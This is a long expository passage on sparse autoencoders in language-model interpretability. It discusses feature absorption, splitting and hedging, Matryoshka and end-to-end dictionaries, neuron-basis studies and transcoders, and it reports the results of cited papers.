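One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines missed words and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. The latent fired on a series of S-words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent normally would.

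The researchers then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. For "short", zeroing the word's own latent had a far larger effect than zeroing any other. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, zeroing it had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the part of that latent that represented the parent feature.

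Chanin and colleagues turned this into a general measure. They counted a case of absorption when the probe correctly classified a word's first letter, the letter's main latents were all inactive, and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. The rate is conservative because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has moved the letter information to the position where it produces its answer.

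They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other language models. Absorption rates were higher for wider dictionaries and sparser codes. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents, of which an average of 40 were active per token (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

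### Splitting and composition

If the children cover every case of the parent, the dictionary doesn't need a latent for the parent. Suppose that every punctuation mark in a text is a comma, a full stop or a question mark, and that the parent and all three children have perpendicular directions. A faithful dictionary activates two latents at each mark, with a penalty of 2. A dictionary with one latent for each kind of mark, and none for punctuation in general, has a penalty of √2. This is feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows.

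Researchers disagree about how much harm splitting does. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase l and another for words starting with a capital L. They did not consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to recognise and the finer distinction may be useful. Bussmann and colleagues are more worried, because the language model may use the general concept when the dictionary no longer has a latent for it. The concept's direction then remains only as a component that the specific latents share. They cite work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who doubled the size of a dictionary and found that only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as before, but more sparsely.

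A sparsity penalty can also combine features that are not nested. If colours and shapes vary independently, a single latent for "red triangle" incurs a smaller penalty than one for "red" and one for "triangle". The earlier dictionary with a latent for every subset of three directions had a lower L1 penalty for the same reason. Bussmann and colleagues call this composition. Each extra latent can reduce the penalty in one of these ways, so a larger dictionary can have a lower training loss but be less useful for finding concepts.

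### Hedging

Suppose a smaller dictionary has room for only one latent to represent "starts with S" and "short". If the latent's direction is f₁, it reconstructs "sun" perfectly but misses f₂ whenever the word is "short", for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the direction towards f₂ makes the reconstruction of "sun" slightly worse and that of "short" much better. Without bias terms, the best tilt is about 13°. The direction's f₂ component is then 0.24 times its f₁ component, and the error falls to 0.038.

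Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this effect in *Feature Hedging* (2025). They trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two features with these same probabilities, and the latent mixed in the child at about a quarter of the parent's strength. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the child never occurs alone and including it therefore does not make the latent fire more often.

Hedging also occurs when features are correlated but not nested. In a second experiment, the other feature was present in 20 per cent of inputs that had the first feature and 10 per cent of those that did not. The latent again mixed in some of the other feature, although here a strong enough penalty prevented it. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, so that the features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the other feature, and a stronger penalty made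 no difference. With two latents instead of one, the autoencoder recovered both features exactly, whether their correlation was positive or negative.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption, which gets worse as the dictionary widens. A researcher who shrinks the dictionary to avoid absorption can expect more hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an autoencoder's latents, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part of its direction that a new latent now represents. They compared this change with the change along random directions, and trained an unextended copy on the same data as a control. Hedging was much more severe in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but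 it was still present at 65,536.

A case study added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent came to fire on references to style sheets in web pages. Of the old latents, the one for "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use to link to style sheets and other files, lost the most along the new latent's direction.

### The wrong number of active latents

Hedging can occur even in a dictionary with enough latents, if too few of them are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with 50 correlated features, all at right angles to each other in a 100-dimensional space. Each input contained 11 features on average. An autoencoder with an average of 11 active latents learned the features exactly. With 18 active latents, it still learned many of them correctly, but with 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

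This happens because mixing correlated features lowers the reconstruction error. With 5 active latents, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Mixing lets each active latent account for some of what the inactive ones leave out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. In a smaller experiment with two features present on average, they started an autoencoder at the correct solution and allowed it 1.8 active latents, and training moved it away from that solution.

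Negative correlations make this worse, because most concepts have nothing to do with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter", even though the language model need not represent any opposite of Harry Potter.

These results undermine the common practice of judging sparse autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents and preferring the method with the lowest curve. When the number of active latents is below the true number, the plot would rank a wrong dictionary above the correct one. The same mismatch between reconstruction and the quality of the latents appears in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger set of artificial data with known features that are correlated, nested and in superposition.

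For real models, the right number of active latents is unknown. In the artificial data, the average similarity between the dictionary's directions was lowest at the correct number, because directions that contain pieces of the same features resemble one another. In autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and the latents detected known concepts best at around that number. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse, although they trust their measure more to rule out low values than to find an exact optimum.

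There may also be no single right number of active latents. With 750 active in Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed. A JumpReLU autoencoder, which has a separate threshold for each latent, performed better than BatchTopK when many latents were active. In the artificial data, its number of active latents also stayed near the correct one over a wide range of penalty strengths.

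### Dependence over time

Features also recur from one token to the next. A story about Harry Potter is still about Harry Potter several sentences later. The sparsity penalty for a passage is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that this sum corresponds to a statistical prior in which latents are independent across tokens and have the same distribution at every token.

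In the language models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the activation vectors for the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance of the current one. The number of dimensions needed to describe the vectors also grew with position in the text, which suggests that more features are present later in a passage.

An independent prior still lets latents recur when the text calls for it, but a tight limit on how many can be active is a stricter constraint. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activation vectors near some point vary smoothly in at least as many dimensions as there are latents allowed to be active, an autoencoder with low error must use different sets of latents for some points that are close together. This breaks one smooth structure into pieces with separate latents, which they suggest causes some feature splitting. The problem affects TopK autoencoders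 most, because they allow the same number of active latents at every token.

Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to existing sparse autoencoders, divides each activation vector into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new, and looks for a sparse code only for the new part. This resembles Barlow's 1989 suggestion that the brain compares incoming messages with a model of what usually happens. The predictable part revealed the boundaries between events in stories and the correct structure of sentences whose opening words suggest a different structure. Existing sparse autoencoders did poorly on both.

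### When training finds neither solution

Training may not find the dictionary that has the lower penalty in the calculation for "short". *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, September 2026) reported the first results of an experiment that Levine had posed as an open problem, to find out when a sparse autoencoder recovers nested features and when it merges them.

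Plascencia generated data from 256 known features in 64 dimensions, a fourfold superposition. The features could form up to 128 parent-child pairs, and Plascencia varied the number of nested pairs, the strength of the L1 penalty and the size of the dictionary. Without nesting, an average input contained about eight features. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders, 20 for each of ten settings. Recovery required every feature to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counted as merging two features if it was close to a combination of them.

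None of the 200 autoencoders recovered the full dictionary, and none contained a merged latent. All reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. In the setting with no nested pairs, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on an average input, compared with the eight features present. In a typical setting, half of the features had no latent whose similarity to them was above about 0.6. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

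In the setting with the best alignment, doubling the number of updates raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also trained 3,300 autoencoders across all 165 settings with a faster, more common method, and again found neither full recovery nor merging. A third of these autoencoders had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features, but the other 2,200 had enough.

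The failure also occurred when no features were nested, so nesting does not explain it. The experiment probably differed from the tests of absorption mainly in how crowded the space was. The four-feature test had perpendicular directions and usually no more than one feature present at a time, whereas Plascencia's features overlapped and several were normally present together. The experiment also used only the plain L1 autoencoder. Its nested children were much rarer than other features, so it cannot separate the effects of nesting and rarity.

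Plascencia's results show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly while recovering almost none of the features. They don't show that training missed the minimum of its own objective. The theory that predicts merging covers two features and a code that solves the optimisation problem exactly for each input. Plascencia's autoencoders had many features and an encoder that computes the code in one pass, so their best solution may be different. The results also aren't evidence against absorption in Gemma-2-2B, where latents match first letters well enough for the gaps to be noticeable.

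### Matryoshka autoencoders and other repairs

Bussmann and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka autoencoder as a remedy for absorption and splitting. It trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. Their main experiment used five dictionaries, consisting of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents and all 65,536. Each had to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, and the loss was the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

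Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for "short" is only in a larger one. The "starts with S" latent can no longer be inactive on "short" without making the smallest dictionary's reconstruction worse, because that dictionary has no other latent to supply the missing direction. Training therefore favors keeping the general latent active alongside the specific one.

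In a language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had one for Lily and another for female names that had no such gaps.

On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder of the same size.

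| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 per cent longer. Reconstruction was slightly worse, as one would expect when a dictionary uses two active latents when one would be enough. When the researchers put the reconstructions back into the language model, it predicted text about as well as with the ordinary autoencoder, at least when more latents were active.

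A less visible drawback of Matryoshka autoencoders is that their smallest dictionary is a narrow autoencoder, and narrow autoencoders hedge. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues noticed that absorption makes the parent's encoder subtract part of the child, while hedging makes it add some. They therefore gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that the two distortions would cancel.

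In an artificial example with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave a nearly perfect result. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them, and the best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common. On Gemma-2-2B, setting each dictionary's weight to three-quarters of the next larger one's improved several measures over both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka designs. One measure of how well latents isolate a concept was better with more weight on the smaller dictionaries, which the researchers could not fully explain.

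*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting keeps early latents general but does not guarantee that the same useful ones will appear in another training run or at another level of sparsity. A strict hierarchy may also be the wrong structure for some features. The word "short", for example, has at least two parents, because it starts with S and is an adjective. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes an autoencoder that learns a graph of general and specific features, in which one child can have several parents.

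These repairs add an assumption that sparsity does not supply. A Matryoshka autoencoder is built on the assumption that general features should be able to describe the input by themselves, and it lets parent and child features fire together. In the "short" example, the faithful code it is designed to learn has higher total correlation than the sparser one, so recovering the parent means giving up some of the redundancy reduction that Barlow's rule would achieve.

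### Does the network use both features?

Whether absorption is an error depends on how the network uses the two features. If later layers use "starts with S" for every S-word and "short" for the word's meaning, a faithful dictionary needs both latents active on "short". If those layers use only "short" and "S-words other than short", the absorbing dictionary is the faithful one.

Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short" favours the first possibility, because the model used the general direction even though the general latent had missed the word. The cases counted in their absorption rates extend part of this evidence to many other words. However, the absorption measure does not require removing the shared direction separately, so the evidence that the model relies on that direction in particular is strongest for "short".

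The same evidence suggests that an absorbing dictionary could mislead someone trying to describe the model's computation. A later layer can read the first letter from one direction in the activation vector. In the dictionary, the same step would seem to involve the main latent for S and every word-specific latent that had absorbed the S feature. Chanin and colleagues warn that describing the model's behaviour may take many more latents than expected.

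Their prompts asked for the first letter, though, so the model had to use it. The results do not show how often the model uses first letters in ordinary text, or that it needs the general feature in other nested pairs. For punctuation, Bussmann and colleagues say only that the model might use the general concept. It might also treat commas and question marks separately and never use what they have in common. A dictionary without a latent for punctuation would then be missing nothing. The L1 penalty would favour that dictionary whether or not the model uses the general concept, because the penalty depends on which features occur together and not on what later layers use.

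## What counts as a feature the network has learned

Premise 4 of the argument from Barlow to the sparse dictionary is that trained networks represent the real factors behind their data. Even where this is true, it does not settle what a network has learned, because a network can represent a variable without using it. Researchers also use at least four different criteria for whether a network has learned a feature, and a variable can meet some of these and fail others.

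### Four criteria

- An observer can decode the variable from the activations.
- Changing the variable in the activations changes the network's output.
- The weights of later layers read the variable, meaning that their results depend on the directions that store it.
- A single neuron carries the variable.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activation vector is (u, 3v). The variables u and v are independent, and each is 1 in a tenth of inputs and 0 otherwise. The next layer has weights (1, 0), so it computes the output from the first neuron alone. We can decode v exactly by dividing the second activation by 3, but changing v doesn't affect the output because the second neuron's weight is 0. The variable v also has a neuron to itself, so it meets the first and fourth criteria but fails the other two.

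A sparse autoencoder trained on this layer would learn v first. With only one latent, its average squared error would be 0.1 if the latent represented v and 0.9 if it represented u. Reconstruction error depends on how much a variable contributes to the activations, regardless of how later layers use it.

Another reason decoding is a weak test is that a powerful decoder can work out a variable that the network never computed. For example, a decoder could use any vector that identifies the current word to look up how many vowels the word has.

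The second criterion implies the third, since activations can affect the output only through later weights. The third does not imply the second, because two later units may read the same variable with opposite signs, so that their effects cancel. A later unit may also compute ReLU(v − 2) for a variable v that is always 0 or 1, in which case its weights read v but it always outputs 0. Setting v to 5 would raise that output to 3, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network uses v, so a good intervention uses only values that occur naturally.

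A learned feature therefore has to be present in the activations and affect the output when it varies within its normal range. It does not need its own neuron. The earlier case of two features rotated by 45° showed that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists two other ways this can happen. The network may represent its features nonlinearly, or it may have a compositional representation with no separate features.

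### Edges, orientations and hues

Task training and sparse coding produce the most similar features in the first layer of vision networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, using an objective with no penalty on activity. Many of its 96 first-layer filters still became edge-like patterns with particular orientations and scales, much like the basis functions that Olshausen and Field had learned with a sparsity penalty. Others responded to blobs of colour.

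The network uses these filters, because everything it computes about an image passes through them. This is evidence that a sparsity objective can find learned features. But the agreement is in the first layer, where the statistics of natural scenes constrain the filters most, and sparse coding provides no comparable benchmark for deeper layers.

Training on a task can also produce something that looks like efficient coding. People notice small changes of angle more easily near the horizontal and vertical than near the diagonals, and the usual explanation is that a visual system with limited resources devotes them to common inputs. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for the same bias in three kinds of network trained on ImageNet. They rotated a striped pattern slightly and measured how much each layer's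 activations changed. All three networks were most sensitive near the horizontal and vertical, especially in their deeper layers.

Networks with random weights did not have this pattern. When the researchers rotated all the training images by 45°, sensitivity to diagonals rose and sensitivity to horizontals and verticals fell, though not completely. They traced part of the remaining effect to the design of some networks, which pool their inputs over overlapping patches of a rectangular grid. Hue was a cleaner test because the grid should not affect it. Sensitivity to each hue followed how common it was in the photographs, and when the researchers shifted every hue by 90° and trained again, the sensitivity shifted too.

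These networks had no noise and more internal units than pixels, so scarce resources are an unlikely explanation. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the pattern to gradient descent, which improves a network in many small steps and learns common features first. They illustrate this with a linear network that has to reproduce its input. A perfect solution exists and treats all components of the image equally, but training approaches it unevenly. In the simplest case, with one layer and weights that start at zero, the weight on a component with variance s after training time t is

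w(t) = 1 − exp(−st).

When a component with variance 4 has reached 86 per cent of its final weight, one with variance 1 has reached only 39 per cent. If training stops at any finite time, the network is more sensitive to the component with higher variance.

This result is a reason not to read too much into an efficient-looking code. A network can match its sensitivity to the frequency of its inputs without any pressure to save neurons or activity. It can also represent a variable more strongly than the task requires, partly because the variable is prominent in the data. A reconstruction objective favours such variables. The result concerns only sensitivity and does not show that the units are sparse or independent.

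### How a language model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines a variable that meets the first three criteria but does not fit the idea of one feature per direction. The study looks at how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it usually placed line breaks correctly by the third line.

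The average activation vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe still recovered the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, so a probe's high accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues set the curve's six-dimensional subspace to zero in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Then, 42 characters into a line, they replaced the part of the activations encoding the character count with the average for a different count. The model's line-break predictions changed accordingly. Because the substituted values were averages from real text, this test avoids much of the problem of unnatural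 interventions.

The study also identified weights that use the count. An attention head, the component that moves information between tokens, compares a vector from the current token with vectors from earlier ones and attends most where the dot product is large. Some heads rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Their attention to the previous line break therefore rises as the current line fills up, whatever the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate the remaining space more precisely than any one of them could.

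The rotation explains why the model needs a curve. If it stored each number along a single direction, a dot product would only multiply them, and the result would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. A straight representation would also have to fit 150 values along one ray, so either the largest would be enormous or neighbouring values would be hard to tell apart.

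Gurnee and colleagues had found the curve using a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. Ten of its latents each covered part of the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. At most counts, two latents were active, and their relative strengths showed where the count fell between them. Together, the ten reproduced the curve well, with slight kinks.

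A simpler curve shows why a sparsity penalty produces such a division. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has N latents at equal intervals around it. The exact code with the lowest L1 penalty for a point uses the two nearest latents, and the penalty averaged over the circle is tan(π/N)/(π/N). This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.03 for ten, and 1.0003 for a hundred. The penalty keeps falling as the division gets finer, but adding latents beyond about ten reduces it very little.

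In the counting study, dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, although some researchers had worried that a larger dictionary would keep dividing a curve without limit. Some splitting did occur. Three latents covered roughly the same counts, from 20 to 45, but one responded at all line widths, another responded more strongly to wide lines, and the third responded more strongly near the end of the line.

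The dictionary's account is therefore accurate but more complicated than it needs to be, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. It describes one variable as ten features, and a single rotation as a large set of interactions between them. But when they first tried to understand the behaviour with probes and interventions alone, they made little progress, because they did not know which variables to look for until they examined the latents.

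This case also qualifies premise 4. In the version Klindt and colleagues defend, the activation vector is a linear mixture of the real factors. The character count is a real factor that the model represents and uses, but the activations follow a curve as the count increases. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, such features would do little harm as long as representations are linear in a mathematical sense, meaning that features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. The note describes this property as much deeper than the requirement that each feature have one dimension.

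It is less clear how often networks use curves of this kind. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied how three smaller models represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found one-dimensional curves divided among latents when the identity of nearby tokens was enough to determine the variable. When the model had to combine information across positions or extract a meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

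Such a curve also takes time to become useful. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Marmik Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at one fixed width. Early in training, removing the subspace for the character count had no effect. As the curve formed, removing that subspace damaged the predictions more and more.

### Neurons with one main job

The case for sparse autoencoders began with the difficulty of interpreting single neurons. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is the most natural computational unit of a network but turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Several groups challenged this view in late 2026. They mostly studied the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each of these neurons computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number,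 and adds the result back to the stream.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, how many jobs the neurons of the language model Qwen3-32B have. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many apparently unrelated responses had developed from one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

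Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. The next month, Cammarata's colleagues reported more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP units, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero on every pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents describe what each neuron does. From these descriptions, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the test compared these passages with random text, which makes the task easier.

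Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. In about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel writer John. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The 1 per cent figure does not by itself establish that each neuron has a single function, because a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions.

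A network can use many neurons for one feature even when each neuron has only one job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to the fact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the parts of a model that produce particular behaviours and found that MLP neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. If this holds generally, ordinary training already produces a sparse set of units in the MLP layers, so obtaining one doesn't require a second network with a sparsity penalty.

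Estimates differ on how sparse these units are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, still well above the 7.8 per cent in Tigges and colleagues' experiment. However, the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold. These results weaken the claim that a few neurons suffice for each token, but the study did not test how many functions each neuron has.

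Superposition also remains in the residual stream despite these findings. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each writes its own vector into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles, however clean the neurons are. Sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream therefore still have to separate overlapping directions, but the directions they find can now be compared with a natural dictionary, the neurons' own vectors.

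### Which latents the network reads

Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting the texts that activate it. This can show when a variable is present, but not what the network does with it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead compare the direction that a latent writes into the residual stream with the network's weights. Comparing it with the weights that turn the final residual stream into predictions gives the tokens that the latent makes more likely. Comparing it with the query and key weights of the next attention layer indicates whether the latent changes what a token attends to, or how much attention the token attracts.

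About 24 per cent of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "cold" and "freezer". These figures depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. They set the cut-off for each of their three measures at its median in one layer, so an eighth of that layer's latents would have passed all three cut-offs even if the measures were unrelated.

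Interventions gave firmer evidence. Liu and Deng set each of 100 selected latents per layer in two models to zero on the text that activated it most strongly. This changed the score of the latent's most closely associated token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Setting other latents of matched size, active at the same position, to zero changed the score by 0.02 to 0.13.

A second group of latents affected which tokens the model attended to. At the median, removing a latent identified from the weights as important to a token's attention query changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a matched latent. In the Gemma-2 models, the number of these latents rose and fell from layer to layer as the models alternated between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Llama-3.1-8B, which does not alternate, showed no such variation.

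These results show that many latents in existing dictionaries have directions that the network uses. A latent that fails might still matter, because the tests leave out the next layer's MLP neurons. The interventions also used each latent's strongest activation, where an effect is easiest to find.

### Training a dictionary to preserve the output

Instead of checking for use afterwards, one can build it into the objective. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the language model in place of the original activation vector and ran the remaining layers. Their end-to-end loss is

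KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁,

where y is the model's original probability distribution over the next token and ŷ is the distribution after the replacement. The KL divergence measures the difference between them and is zero when they agree. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty with weight φ. In the example with activation vector (u, 3v), this loss would favour a latent for u, because losing v changes nothing in the output.

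The comparison covered three autoencoders on layer 6 of GPT-2 small that worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts. The third was also trained to reproduce the activations of all later layers.

| Training objective | Latents active per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct this layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
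| Preserve the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary autoencoder needed more than twice as many active latents as the end-to-end one to achieve the same result. Braun and colleagues conclude that it used latents for features that mattered little to the output, and they found one such direction that it kept and the third autoencoder dropped. The end-to-end latents also pointed in more distinct directions, which suggests less feature splitting.

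Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. A more fundamental drawback is that different computations can lead to the same output. With the pure end-to-end loss, the activations in every later layer differed much more from the original ones, so the altered model may have reached its predictions by another route. Adding the later layers to the objective largely solved this problem but required a few more active latents. The latents found with the pure end-to-end loss also varied between random seeds.

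End-to-end training does not prevent absorption. In the "starts with S" and "short" example, the faithful and absorbing dictionaries both reconstruct perfectly, so the KL divergence is zero for both and the sparsity penalty still favours the absorbing one. This kind of objective can discard variables that the network ignores, but it cannot show how the network divides up the ones it uses.

Later work made the method cheaper and its benefits look more modest. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders in the ordinary way and switched for the last 25 million tokens to the loss

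½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL),

with α adjusted in every batch to make the two terms equal. This brief step reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 20 to 50 per cent, and usually did as well as full end-to-end training on the same amount of data. It did worse when only 20 latents could be active. Full end-to-end training needs about four times the computation at each step, and the total can grow much further because researchers can no longer reuse stored activations for several autoencoders.

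Karvonen also found that a very small, rank-2 correction to the autoencoder captured more than half of the improvement. This suggests that much of the original error had a simple common source, and that ordinary training had already found most of the directions the output depends on. In separate tests of the latents' quality, autoencoders with an L1 penalty became better at isolating known concepts but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier.

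*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to work with a fixed autoencoder. This takes less compute than end-to-end training, but it changes the network that the autoencoder was supposed to describe.

### Selecting latents by attribution

A less expensive way to take account of use is to train a dictionary for reconstruction and then keep the latents that matter to the model's predictions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* scores a latent on each token by

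|a · (g · w)|,

where a is the latent's activity, w is its direction, and g is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation vector. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the latent's contribution disappeared. In the example with u and v, the gradient along v is always zero, so a latent for v would score zero however active it was.

The method trains a Matryoshka autoencoder on the usual sum of reconstruction errors. It ranks the latents in the smallest dictionary by their scores on the tokens where they matter most, and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90 per cent of the total score. It then starts a new autoencoder with the encoder weights of those latents fixed and all other weights random. After seven such cycles on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections. New autoencoders with about 65,000 latents each,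 including these 197, had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders and better separated related attributes, such as a city's country and its language. However, automatically generated explanations of the latents became much less accurate when few latents were active.

As a control, the researchers fixed 197 random directions in place of the selected core. These gradually fell out of use during training, while the core stayed in use. This supports the claim that the core is useful for reconstruction, which is a weaker claim than that it has a causal role in the model. In their main experiments, the researchers also exempted the core latents from the limit on active latents, so the part of the dictionary they trusted most had no sparsity constraint.

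Finding a core takes a lot of compute because it requires repeated training, but later autoencoders can reuse the core with no extra compute. The score can also miss important latents, because a gradient predicts only the effect of a small change. If either of two latents is enough to produce an answer, slightly weakening one has no effect, so both may score zero.

### Transcoders and parameter decomposition

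An ordinary autoencoder describes the state of a network at one point. A transcoder describes a step of its computation. As nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, explains, it usually learns to predict the output of an MLP block from the block's input. Its loss in the simplest form is

‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

A transcoder doesn't need a latent for a variable that doesn't affect the block's output, even if that variable is prominent in the input x. But it may still learn latents for parts of the output that no later layer uses.

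In 2024, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda tested transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. The main advantage of transcoders was that they made computations easier to trace, because fixed weights connect a latent in one layer's transcoder to latents in the next. But a transcoder replaces part of the network and may produce similar outputs by a different mechanism. Attention also needs separate treatment, because it mixes information between tokens. nuppal trained one kind of transcoder for the MLP blocks and two other kinds for attention to replace the whole of GPT-2.

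Parameter decomposition divides up the network's own weights instead of introducing a substitute mechanism. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an attribution-based version in January 2025. It approximates the full list of weights θ as a sum of components, θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + …, and its loss has three parts. The first penalises any difference between the sum and the real weights. The second trains the few components with the highest attribution on an input to reproduce the network's output on their own. The third favours simple components, meaning those whose weight matrices have low rank.

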